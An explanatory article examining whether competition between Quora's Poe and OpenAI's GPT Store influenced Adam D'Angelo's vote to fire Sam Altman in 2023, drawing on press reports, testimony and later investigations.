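# Adam D'Angelo, Poe and the GPT Store in OpenAI's 2023 board crisis

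## What were Poe and the GPT Store, and where did D'Angelo stand between them?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors who voted to fire him, was also chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website. Quora owned Poe, a platform on which people talk to chatbots from several AI companies and build their own. Eleven days before the vote, OpenAI had announced customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and a GPT Store in which to find them. The similarity to Poe soon prompted a theory on X, reported by Search Engine Journal (2023), that Poe had something to do with the firing.

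### The board and its arithmetic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation, including the business that sold ChatGPT. Investors had no vote on who ran the company, not even Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In its statement on the firing, OpenAI (2023) called these three independent directors and said they held no equity in OpenAI. That assurance did not cover equity in other companies, and D'Angelo had put $20 million of his own money into Quora in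 2012.

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove a director in writing, without a meeting or advance warning. On a board of six, that took four votes. Altman was not going to vote for his own removal, and the other directors didn't tell Brockman about the plan and removed him as chairman the same day. All four remaining directors therefore had to agree. If D'Angelo had voted no or abstained, Altman would have stayed. The same is true of Sutskever, McCauley and Toner, so the vote count shows that D'Angelo could have stopped the firing, but not whether he helped start it. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had all left the board earlier in 2023. Had all three stayed, removal would have taken five votes.

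The board fired Altman on a Friday and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, although he had voted for the firing. Late on Tuesday, Altman got his job back under a new board of three: Bret Taylor of Salesforce as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* noted at the time that D'Angelo was the only member to carry over from the old board.

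### Poe before DevDay

D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018, four years before ChatGPT and Poe existed. He had been Facebook's first chief technology officer, and in 2009 he founded Quora with Charlie Cheever, another Facebook engineer. He and Altman already had business ties. When Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young startups, it invested in Quora and admitted the company to its summer programme, although Quora was much further along than the startups it normally accepted. Altman explained the decision in *Quora in the next YC batch*, where he wrote that "Adam D'Angelo is awesome".

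Poe followed ChatGPT by a few weeks. D'Angelo announced it in December 2022 as an invitation-only test on iOS, and said the name was short for "Platform for Open Exploration" (announcement reproduced in Gruber, 2022). Quora opened the app to all iPhone users in early February 2023, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Gruber (2023). D'Angelo's seat on OpenAI's board was already public, and TechRadar's launch report, *Quora wants to help you talk like ChatGPT*, mentioned it in passing.

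Poe depended on other companies' models from the start. When it opened to the public, it ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival AI developer, and D'Angelo said, in remarks that afaqs! carried, that he expected to add many more. By the autumn, Poe had added Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. D'Angelo told VentureBeat that autumn that Quora was paying OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for inference, the running of a model each time a user sends it a message. Poe's revenue came from subscriptions, which had started in the spring. Subscribers paid $20 a month, mainly for access to stronger models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude+.

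In April 2023 Quora let users make their own bots on Poe. According to TechPlugged's *Poe’s AI chatbot app empowers users to create custom bots*, users picked an existing bot, either Claude or ChatGPT, and wrote a prompt that directed it to a narrow task. Other people could then use the result on Poe as a separate bot. Quora later added a second method for programmers, who could run a bot on their own server and connect it to Poe through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software call another. These bots could use any model their makers chose.

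Quora introduced payments for bot makers on 25 October 2023, twelve days before OpenAI's event. PYMNTS, citing D'Angelo's blog post, reported that a maker whose bot brought in a new subscriber would receive a share of what that subscriber paid. Makers would also be able to set a fee for each message once Quora had built the system for it. The scheme covered both kinds of bot and was open first to US residents.

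The reasons D'Angelo gave VentureBeat were partly administrative. Quora could negotiate contracts with three or four large suppliers but not with thousands of small ones, so it needed standing terms that anyone could accept. He also had a larger ambition, and compared Poe to the web browser, which made it cheap to put up a website and so led to a great many websites. VentureBeat called Poe a would-be "app store of conversational AI" in its headline, a phrase that also fairly describes what OpenAI announced less than two weeks later.

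### What OpenAI announced on 6 November

A good part of DevDay, OpenAI's first developer conference, held in San Francisco, concerned the API through which other companies use OpenAI's models. Altman promised these customers models that had more recent knowledge and could take in around 300 pages of text at once. The Daily Beast (2023) also reported a programme named Copyright Shield, which offered legal protection to users facing copyright suits. Quora was one of the API customers, so these announcements probably helped Poe.

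GPTs were the other half, and Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents* considered them the event's main novelty. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023), many heavy users of ChatGPT kept lists of carefully written prompts and pasted them in by hand. A GPT did this for them. To make one, a user described the assistant in conversation, gave it instructions and extra files, and chose its abilities, such as searching the web or making images. This required no code, though programmers could add "actions" that connected a GPT to an outside service such as a shop or an email inbox. Makers could keep a GPT to themselves, restrict it to their company or share it with everyone.

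OpenAI said the store would open "later this month". It would carry GPTs from makers whose identity OpenAI had verified, and it would have a search function, leaderboards and a selection featured by OpenAI's staff. Makers would earn money based on how many people used their GPTs, starting "in the coming months", but OpenAI named no rate. When the board voted on 17 November, paying ChatGPT customers could already build GPTs, but the store had not opened and the payments had not started.

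### Rival and customer

| | Poe, early November 2023 | GPTs and the GPT Store, as OpenAI announced them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building without code | Write a prompt on top of an existing bot; available since April | Describe the assistant in conversation, add files and abilities; available to paying users from 6 November |
| Building with code | Connect a bot on the maker's own server, with any model | Connect a GPT to outside services through actions |
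| Discovery | Users find and chat with other people's bots inside the app | Store with search, leaderboards and featured GPTs, due later in November |
| Pay for makers | Share of revenue from new subscribers, live since 25 October; fee per message to come | Payment by usage, in the coming months |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and smaller developers | OpenAI only |

The two products overlapped most in the first row. Someone who had written good instructions for a chemistry tutor might want to run them on an OpenAI model. Before DevDay, Poe was an obvious place to publish that tutor to strangers. Afterwards, the tutor's maker could paste the same instructions into ChatGPT and get much the same result. Both companies wanted to attract makers like this and sell monthly subscriptions to the people who used their tutors.

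OpenAI had the better position in this contest. It ran its own models, whereas Quora had to pay a supplier for every answer. It also had ChatGPT's audience, which had passed 100 million users in January 2023. Quora could send its own audience to Poe, which a16z, the venture capital firm that later led a funding round for Poe, put at more than 400 million people. But that figure comes from an investor promoting its own investment, and people who read answers on a website may not want to pay for a chatbot.

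The GPT Store did not offer Poe's choice of models. People could put the same question to Claude and GPT-4 on Poe, or publish a bot that ran on a small developer's model, but they could do neither in ChatGPT. D'Angelo had been stressing this choice of models. He told VentureBeat that he was especially interested in "long tail creators", meaning people with a talent for training models or with unusual data. Few of them would have had much use for a store that offered only variations on ChatGPT.

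Quora was OpenAI's customer as well as its competitor. OpenAI earned money from each message that a Poe user sent to one of its models, so it benefited to some degree from Poe's growth. The arrangement was less comfortable for Quora, which relied on OpenAI for part of what it sold while OpenAI was now trying to attract the same bot makers and subscribers. Poe and ChatGPT had both been selling access to GPT-4 since the spring. DevDay extended the competition to user-built bots, the part of Poe in which Quora had just begun to invest money.

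As Quora's chief executive and a large investor in it, D'Angelo stood to lose if GPTs drew bot makers away from Poe. He also stood to lose if OpenAI fell into disorder, because Poe's subscribers were paying to use its models.

### What became of the two products

OpenAI delayed the GPT Store's opening from November to December and then to January 2024, according to OODA Loop. By then, users had made more than 3 million GPTs in two months, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. The store opened with the leaderboard and featured selections but without payments, as VentureBeat noted that day. OpenAI promised a revenue programme for makers in the first quarter, starting with those in the United States. Quora took its own second step, the fee per message, on 8 April 2024. Makers set the price in "compute points", Poe's internal currency, and could convert their earnings to cash, according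 to *Poe Rolls Out ‘Price Per Message’ Generative AI Chatbot Monetization* (2024).

OpenAI is now closing GPTs down. A user noted in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that by 18 August 2026 people with personal ChatGPT accounts could no longer create or publish new ones. In early October, França (2026) reported in *Por que a OpenAI desistiu dos GPTs personalizados* that the retirement would reach every version of ChatGPT, from the free plan to Enterprise, the plan for large organisations. OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives the timetable for Enterprise. Most Enterprise customers lost the ability to make new GPTs on 26 October, and the standard retirement date is 11 December 2026, extended to 11 February 2027 for certain government workspaces and for customers who obtain a deferral. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration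 FAQ* warns that the dates for other plans may differ. The company wants makers to move their work to plugins, which combine instructions, reference files and connections to other apps.

Poe has outlasted its rival. In spring 2026 its App Store listing advertised more than a million custom bots, and its page for creators still offered both a fee per message and a reward for bringing in subscribers. That is fewer bots than the 3 million GPTs created by January 2024, but neither number is a good measure of success, because both include those that people made once and abandoned. Poe's survival also doesn't settle how threatening GPTs looked in November 2023, when D'Angelo had only OpenAI's announcement to go on.

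D'Angelo ran Quora for another three years and kept his seat on OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he handed the chief executive's job to John Peacock and became executive chair of Quora's board.

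## Why did people suspect that Poe was behind the firing?

The board gave one reason for firing Altman, that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and offered no example. People on X looked up the directors and easily found D'Angelo's other job. That same day, Nathan Baschez, founder of the AI writing app Lex, posted that Poe was a direct competitor to ChatGPT. Many similar posts followed. They led to the Poe theory, the idea that D'Angelo voted to fire Altman wholly or partly because GPTs and the GPT Store threatened Poe.

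### How the theory spread

The next day, the blogger John Loeber examined the issue more carefully in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which pieced together the board's membership since 2015 from archived web pages and OpenAI's tax filings. He wrote that Poe partly relied on OpenAI and partly competed with it, which was "too close", and that D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe. Reid Hoffman had left the board over a less direct conflict. Loeber was also unhappy that Toner and McCauley both advised the same AI governance group, whose main funder he linked to Anthropic. By his count, half of the six directors had conflicts, but he said he was not accusing any of them of acting on one.

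Many of the posts on X were less careful and treated three claims as one: that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest, that he should have left the board, and that the conflict influenced his vote. The first is hard to dispute, given his job and the overlap between the products. The second is a judgement about how boards ought to work, and someone can hold it while believing that D'Angelo voted honestly. Only the third is the Poe theory, and it needs a different kind of evidence because it concerns his motives in November 2023. Loeber made the first two claims and declined to make the third.

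OpenAI's own executives left people guessing about why the board had fired Altman. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and blamed a breakdown in communication. On Sunday evening Shear, the new interim chief executive, wrote on X that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* compared these statements and concluded that the story "didn't add up". The denials ruled out some explanations but left others open, including the Poe theory. After Altman's return, Alex Heath of The Verge complained in his column *OpenAI’s board needs to say something* that the directors' silence had led to conspiracy theories. Heath had met D'Angelo that spring at an AI conference, where D'Angelo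 had come to talk about Poe, his "pet project".

Press profiles of D'Angelo gave readers more material for speculation, but did not establish why he had wanted Altman out. While the board was still arguing over whether to take Altman back, The Information called D'Angelo the "quiet Silicon Valley insider" complicating his return. One former Quora employee told its reporter that no employee had ever persuaded D'Angelo to change his position. Another said that his trust was hard to earn and easy to lose. Bloomberg published its profile after the settlement. According to the summary in Ben's Bites' *A profile of Adam D'Angelo*, Bloomberg described him as a key figure in the talks that brought Altman back, and noted that he would stay on the board while running a company that competed with ChatGPT. The two accounts are compatible, since D'Angelo could have held up the deal and later helped to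 close it.

### The case for the theory

The suspicion was plausible because Quora had only just begun paying people to make bots for Poe when OpenAI announced a rival product with a much larger audience. D'Angelo had invested heavily in Quora and ran it with little supervision. The Information reported that for years he had kept only one other voting member on its board, Matt Cohler of the venture capital firm Benchmark, who was also a friend. Eleven days after Altman presented the rival product at DevDay, D'Angelo cast one of the four votes needed to remove him. The board would not say what Altman had been less than candid about, and D'Angelo did not explain his vote.

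Of these facts, only Quora's exposure to competition from GPTs bears directly on motive. It gave D'Angelo a reason to want the GPT Store to fail, but people often don't act on such reasons. His board seat and necessary vote gave him the opportunity, but Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had the same opportunity and no known stake in Quora. So the theory can explain one vote at most, and the other three directors must have had other reasons. D'Angelo could have shared those reasons, whether or not Poe also influenced him.

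DevDay had also upset people at OpenAI who had no stake in Poe, which weakens the eleven-day gap between DevDay and the firing as evidence that Poe was behind it. The gap may also be a poor measure of how quickly D'Angelo reacted, because a director could have heard about GPTs before the public did, and Poe had been competing with ChatGPT for subscribers since the spring.

The board's vagueness and D'Angelo's silence are also weak evidence of a commercial motive. A director with such a motive would have wanted to say little, but so would directors who were protecting a source or worried about a lawsuit. All four directors said very little, including Toner, who had no chatbot business to protect and declined to comment when Platformer emailed her. Silence was also in character for D'Angelo. A person who had worked with him at Quora called him a poor communicator and found the board's silence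 "not surprising", according to Today in the Markets' *Who were the OpenAI board members that sacked Sam Altman?* The Information reported that he had resisted spending on marketing and media relations at Quora.

D'Angelo may also have been motivated by concern about AI safety. Today in the Markets noted that when he joined OpenAI's board in 2018, he said that work on AI "with safety in mind" was important and under-appreciated. This is weak evidence for why he voted as he did five years later, since most people joining that board would have said something similar. But he said it four years before he had Poe to defend.

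### Would firing Altman have helped Poe?

Firing Altman would have been an unreliable way to stop GPTs. Paying customers had been building them since 6 November, and the staff who made the product were still at work. If D'Angelo hoped that a new chief executive would drop the GPT Store, Murati, the board's first choice, was an unlikely candidate. She had sat down beside Altman after the DevDay keynote to explain the new platform to reporters (Heath, 2023, *OpenAI wants to be the App Store of AI*).

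Shear fits the theory better. Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* described him as an advocate of a significant slowdown in AI development who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5 and 50 per cent. OpenAI might have released consumer products more slowly with him as chief executive, which would have suited Poe. But the board turned to him only on the third day, after its first plan had failed, and he held the job for about two days, so nobody found out what he would have done with the GPT Store.

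There is no sign that the board tried to withdraw GPTs or cancel the store while in control. In an interview with The Verge, reposted as *Sam Altman seems to admit the existence of “new secret AI project”*, Altman said that employees had kept the products running throughout the crisis and "also shipped new features". He was praising his staff and had good reason to make the company sound healthy, but he had little reason to hide an attack on one of his main products by the people who had just fired him. Still, the board's inaction is only weak evidence in D'Angelo's favour. The directors held power for five days and spent much of that time negotiating, so they might not have acted against the store even if one of them had wanted to.

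Firing Altman also risked giving Poe a new competitor. By late Sunday Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman, along with colleagues who wanted to follow them. According to Stratechery, Microsoft already had a perpetual licence to OpenAI's technology, including source code and trained models, but excluding artificial general intelligence. Altman could have built another GPT Store there with far more money behind him. D'Angelo might not have foreseen Microsoft's offer, but he had known Altman for years and had reason to expect him to keep working.

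### Why the store opened late

The firing did coincide with a delay that helped Poe. OpenAI had promised to open the GPT Store in November 2023 but did not open it until January 2024. It announced the delay in an email to people who had been building GPTs on 30 November, the day after Altman formally returned as chief executive. The email said the store would now launch early in 2024 and explained that "a few unexpected things have been keeping us busy!"

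Bloomberg's *OpenAI delays launch of online store for custom chatbots* (2023) interpreted the "unexpected things" in OpenAI's message as Altman's removal and return. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Chaos Delays GPT Store to 2024* (2023) gave the same reading in its headline, but the article said only that the phrase could refer to those events. This is the obvious reading, since nearly all the staff had threatened to resign. Unfinished work may also have contributed to the delay. Reuters' *OpenAI delays launch of custom GPT store to early 2024* (2023) reported from the same message that the company was continuing to "make improvements" to GPTs in response to customers' comments.

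The email also said that OpenAI had expected to release the store "this month". Bloomberg and The Verge's *OpenAI's GPT store delayed to next year* (2023) both reported this as a plan to open in December. If that is right, OpenAI had already postponed the launch once, from November to December, before telling anyone. But the email was sent on 30 November, so "this month" could mean November, in which case there was only one delay. This matters a little for the Poe theory, because any earlier delay would have been decided between DevDay and the end of November, perhaps while the old board was in charge. Neither outlet reported who set the dates, and OpenAI's spokesperson had nothing to add.

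Altman was running OpenAI again when it announced the delay of the GPT Store. D'Angelo was by then one of three directors, so he might have been able to press for a delay, but none of these reports attributed the decision to him or to the board. Poe also gained little from the delay, because OpenAI's customers kept making GPTs without a store. Quora gained perhaps six weeks in which those GPTs were harder for strangers to find.

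The delay is also not good evidence of what D'Angelo intended on 17 November. If the upheaval caused the delay, it did so through a staff revolt that the directors do not seem to have expected. Heath's understanding was that they knew Altman would fight but had hoped for more time to explain themselves. The delay could have been part of a plan only if D'Angelo foresaw the revolt and saw some advantage in it.

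### What Quora stood to lose

A revolt on that scale also threatened Quora, since Poe's subscribers were paying partly for GPT-4. If most of OpenAI's staff had left, OpenAI might have struggled to keep its models running, let alone improve them. OpenAI's finances were also fragile. A former employee described the company to Platformer as "a money incinerator", and Platformer doubted that it could raise the money it needed after the firing.

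This objection to the theory is reasonable but easy to overstate. Poe also offered other companies' models, so it could have carried on without OpenAI. Under its licence, Microsoft might also have been able to sell Quora much the same models through its cloud service, Azure. And if ChatGPT had failed, some of its users would have looked for another chatbot app and might have chosen Poe. Without knowing how many of Poe's subscribers came for GPT-4, it is impossible to say whether OpenAI's collapse would have hurt Quora more than it helped.

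Quora would have gained most if OpenAI had stayed healthy enough to supply good models but become less eager to compete for Poe's users. Stratechery described the general problem for companies in Quora's position, warning that OpenAI was likely to "clone your functionality". A more cautious chief executive might have done less of that. This is the most plausible version of the Poe theory because it requires only that D'Angelo found the case for a slower, less commercial OpenAI a little more persuasive than he otherwise would have, not that he wanted OpenAI destroyed. He might not have noticed that Poe was affecting his judgement.

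### The other dispute about DevDay

DevDay had a role in the crisis that did not involve Poe, because some people inside OpenAI already thought the company was becoming too commercial. On the night of the firing, the technology journalist Kara Swisher, whose posts Gruber quoted, wrote that Altman's push for profit and speed had put him at odds with those who wanted more caution, and that DevDay had worsened this dispute. The Atlantic, in a passage that Stratechery quoted, described two camps that had coexisted for years until the release of ChatGPT widened the rift between them, so DevDay would have added to an existing conflict.

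Platformer explained the anger by noting that GPTs were a first step towards agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf and a leading worry among AI safety researchers. The release of GPTs "reportedly infuriated Sutskever", who by some accounts led the effort to remove Altman. Stratechery suggested that GPTs and Altman's reported plans for chip and hardware companies might together have been the last straw for the board. Neither article mentioned Poe.

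These early reports relied on unnamed sources, and they are hard to reconcile with Lightcap's statement that the firing had nothing to do with business or safety practices. But Lightcap was not on the board, and Sutskever told employees on the day of the firing that it was necessary to protect OpenAI's mission. If the reports were right, Poe is not needed to explain why the firing came eleven days after DevDay, since DevDay had angered a director who had nothing to gain from Quora. The reports still would not clear D'Angelo, who could have had doubts about the GPT Store because he sincerely thought OpenAI was commercialising too fast, because he was worried about Poe, or for both reasons.

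## What do later accounts and testimony say caused the firing?

Sutskever had wanted Altman removed since well before DevDay. He testified on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year" before he proposed it. He was therefore considering it by autumn 2022, before Quora had announced Poe. He waited because removal did not seem feasible until departures in 2023 left the board without a majority friendly to Altman.

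Most later accounts say that the directors fired Altman because they had stopped trusting him. The accounts differ on how much disputes over AI safety and commerce contributed to that loss of trust, and they say much less about D'Angelo's reasons than about Sutskever's or Toner's.

### The reconstructions of December 2023

*Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, draws on interviews with more than 25 people and describes a year of growing friction. Altman and other directors could not agree on who should fill three empty board seats. In September 2023, Altman met investors in the Middle East about a project to make AI chips, and the board worried that he wasn't sharing all his plans. In October, he promoted another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, to Sutskever's level. Two people said that Sutskever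 then told several directors he might quit, but Sutskever's lawyer called this claim "categorically false".

Another dispute that month concerned a paper Toner had co-written at Georgetown, in which she and her co-authors praised Anthropic for delaying a product and avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had seemed to provoke. Altman told her that the paper could cause problems for OpenAI, which the Federal Trade Commission was investigating. She offered to write the board an apology, and he accepted. He then called other directors and, according to people who knew of the conversations, said that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When directors asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". Two people who knew of the board's discussions told Time that the episode was one of several that convinced the four directors they could not supervise a chief executive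 they did not trust, but that it had not prompted the firing.

In The New York Times' account, D'Angelo had no special part in the decision to fire Altman. He was one of four directors who voted on a 15-minute video call on the afternoon of 16 November, ten days after DevDay and a day before they told Altman. He played a larger part afterwards. When Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, phoned to ask whether Altman had done anything nefarious, D'Angelo said no but offered only generalities. He later proposed Larry Summers as a director, which helped end the stalemate. The reporters identified him as Quora's chief executive and never mentioned Poe.

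The Wall Street Journal, in a reconstruction also from December, reported that in early October Sutskever recommended to some fellow directors that they fire Altman, and cited about 20 occasions on which he believed Altman had misled executives. Weeks of private talks followed. If the October date is right, the directors were discussing Altman's removal about a month before OpenAI announced GPTs.

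### What WilmerHale and Toner said

WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the firing for the new board, had far better access than any reporter. It reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. The firm attributed the firing to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the board and Altman. It found that the firing was not caused by concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or OpenAI's statements to investors, customers or business partners. The firm also concluded that the board had the discretion to fire Altman but that his conduct did not require it. It found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

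That list of rejected causes does not include a director's outside interests, and the summary does not mention Poe, so WilmerHale has not publicly confirmed or dismissed the suspicion about D'Angelo. Its findings count against early reports that DevDay provoked the firing because OpenAI was commercialising too fast, since that would have been a concern about the pace of development.

Toner gave her first long account on a TED podcast in May 2024. Fortune (2024) called her one of the "ringleaders" and reported that she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that he had failed to disclose that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that all four directors who fired him had concluded that they could not believe what he told them.

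This is the closest thing to a colleague's statement of D'Angelo's reasons. Toner was in the discussions, so she could know what he said but not whether his interest in Poe had made him more inclined to distrust Altman.

### Dishonesty or ideology?

Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal supplied much of the detail in *The Optimist*, her biography of Altman, published in May 2025. *OpenAI #12*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses an excerpt published that March. In one episode, Altman told the board that OpenAI's joint safety board, a committee that reviewed new releases, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner found that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of the excerpt, dates this to winter 2022. Altman also let Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval and did not tell the directors.

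In Hagey's account, Murati was a central figure. She complained that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever he disagreed with her. Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with her until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. Much of the directors' evidence still came from her, and in Mowshowitz's summary they stayed quiet after the firing largely to protect her. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's outside lawyer had also advised them to limit what they said. These two reasons explain the silence that had made people suspicious of D'Angelo.

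Mowshowitz did not name D'Angelo or Poe in his summary. He was not neutral, because he had decided long before that Altman deserved to lose his job. He read Hagey's reporting as proof that ordinary CEO misconduct explained the firing.

Karen Hao gave more weight to ideology in *Empire of AI*, also published in May 2025. She conducted more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, including over 90 current or former OpenAI executives and employees, according to the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). According to Big Think's summary of her introduction, she traced the firing to a rift over money. Altman's side thought only a for-profit company could raise enough to build artificial general intelligence, while the other side feared that private capital would keep the technology from serving its intended purpose.

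The two explanations overlap, because a director who worries about safety will care a great deal if the chief executive misreports a safety approval. But they differ in how much Poe could have influenced D'Angelo. If he voted against Altman because he thought him dishonest, his interest in Poe could have done little more than make him readier to believe the complaints. His principles and his business interest are much harder to separate if he was voting against OpenAI's commercial direction. WilmerHale's findings favour the first explanation, although its lawyers relied partly on what the directors told them.

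In April 2026, The New Yorker published a 16,000-word article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which they discussed with Kate Klonick on *Lawfare Daily* (2026). They used internal documents and more than 100 interviews, according to The Trichordist's *@RonanFarrow and @AndrewMarantz*. The documents included the Sutskever memos, which contained allegations that Altman had been misleading and evasive, particularly about safety and governance. The article was mainly about whether Altman could be trusted with so much power, rather than why each director voted as they did.

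### D'Angelo and the Sutskever memos

D'Angelo probably did more than vote for the firing. Sutskever testified that he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked which director had requested the memo on Altman, Sutskever said it was "most likely" D'Angelo, who had asked whether Sutskever had screenshots. A little later he said the request came either from D'Angelo or from the three directors together, and he did not remember when it was made.

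Sutskever had already described his complaints to the directors by then, and they had expressed concern. So D'Angelo seems to have helped turn another director's complaints into a documented case. He had an innocent reason to want documents. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, Hagey's sources said the other directors feared Sutskever might be testing their loyalty to Altman. Screenshots would have helped to reassure them, but would have been just as useful to a director who wanted Altman out for his own reasons.

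It is unclear what D'Angelo did with the memo. Sutskever had suggested people the directors could talk to, including the research leader Bob McGrew, but did not know whether anyone had spoken to them. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked her claims with the people involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Toner and McCauley received the same memo as D'Angelo, and Sutskever did not recall any of the three discussing interviews with the people it named, though D'Angelo might have been expected to insist on more checking because he had run a company for 14 years.

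One item in the memo concerned GPT-4 Turbo, the new model that OpenAI offered its API customers, including Quora, at DevDay. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether the model had to go through the joint safety board. In Hagey's account, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said it did not, and the company's top lawyer denied having said so. Neither GPTs nor Poe comes up in the published parts of Sutskever's testimony.

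Sutskever also described a proposal, made over the weekend after the firing, to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He opposed it, but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. D'Angelo was at least open to the idea, if Sutskever remembered correctly. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The merger would not clearly have helped Poe. Anthropic's leaders might have competed less hard for consumers, but Quora would have had one large supplier instead of two.

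### Where DevDay falls in the order of events

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Autumn 2022 or earlier | Sutskever begins to consider Altman's removal |
| Winter 2022 | Altman tells the board that three GPT-4 enhancements have safety approval; only one has |
| December 2022 | Quora announces Poe |
| During 2023 | Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd leave the board |
| Summer 2023 | A director hears at a dinner party about the Startup Fund's unusual arrangements |
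| Early October 2023 | Sutskever recommends to fellow directors that they fire Altman |
| October 2023 | Dispute over Pachocki's promotion; dispute over Toner's paper |
| Autumn 2023, exact date uncertain | Sutskever compiles the memos and sends them to the independent directors |
| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI announces GPTs and the GPT Store at DevDay |
| 16 November 2023 | Four directors vote to fire Altman |
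| 17 November 2023 | They tell Altman and announce the decision |

Sutskever started the effort to remove Altman, and he had been considering it since before Poe existed, so GPTs were not the original reason for it. The disputes over safety approvals, the Startup Fund, Pachocki's promotion and Toner's paper also came before DevDay. Even if D'Angelo knew about GPTs early, the complaints made by Sutskever, Murati and Toner did not come from him.

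The order of events is weaker evidence about D'Angelo's own decision. The New York Times reported that the four had been talking for months but decided to act in November. D'Angelo may have made up his mind in October or been undecided until after DevDay. Knowing when he asked for screenshots would help, because a request in early October would show that he was working on the case against Altman a month before the announcement, while a request after 6 November would make it much more plausible that GPTs influenced him. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email, though his lawyers kept a copy.

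If D'Angelo turned against Altman before OpenAI announced GPTs, the announcement was not the cause, but competition could still have been, since Poe and ChatGPT were already rivals.

A Slack discussion may also have affected the timing. Two days before the firing, according to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI executives discussed putting more distance between the company and effective altruism in a channel that included Sutskever. Toner had ties to the movement, so Sutskever could have taken the discussion as a sign that her seat was in danger. No director has publicly said that it determined the date of the firing.

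### Altman's version

Altman disputed the charge that he had misled directors about Toner. OpenAI's spokesperson told The New York Times that the directors' account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection". Someone familiar with Altman's thinking told The New Yorker in December 2023 that he admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director, but denied trying to manipulate the board. Like Altman, Sutskever disapproved of the paper. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and testified that he had at one point supported Toner's removal.

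Altman also had explanations for some of the other grievances. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he told the board that his ownership of the Startup Fund was temporary and for tax reasons. He told The Wall Street Journal that giving people temporary leadership roles and later appointing others was part of running OpenAI in a "dynamic" way. Some of what Sutskever took for dishonesty could have been reluctance to disappoint people, though that distinction might not have mattered to an executive who had been promised the same thing as a colleague.

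Both sides repeated their positions at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026. Murati testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman defended his honesty against such attacks, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. When Molo asked him whether he was trustworthy, Altman said "I believe so", but he conceded that he had at times in his life not told the truth, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

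The defence argued that Musk knew of the plans for a for-profit company and sued too late, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The jury found for OpenAI and Altman within two hours, but the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the old board.

Altman's version makes the grievances look weaker, so it is more natural to look for another motive, such as the one the Poe theory proposes. But the directors needed only to believe the complaints to act on them, and Sutskever testified that he "fully believed" what Murati told him.

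### Why Poe is missing

The former directors had good reason to talk about Altman's candour, since it was the explanation they gave on the day they fired him and it justified their decision. Dwelling on a colleague's competing business would have weakened their case, so their failure to mention Poe is little evidence in D'Angelo's favour.

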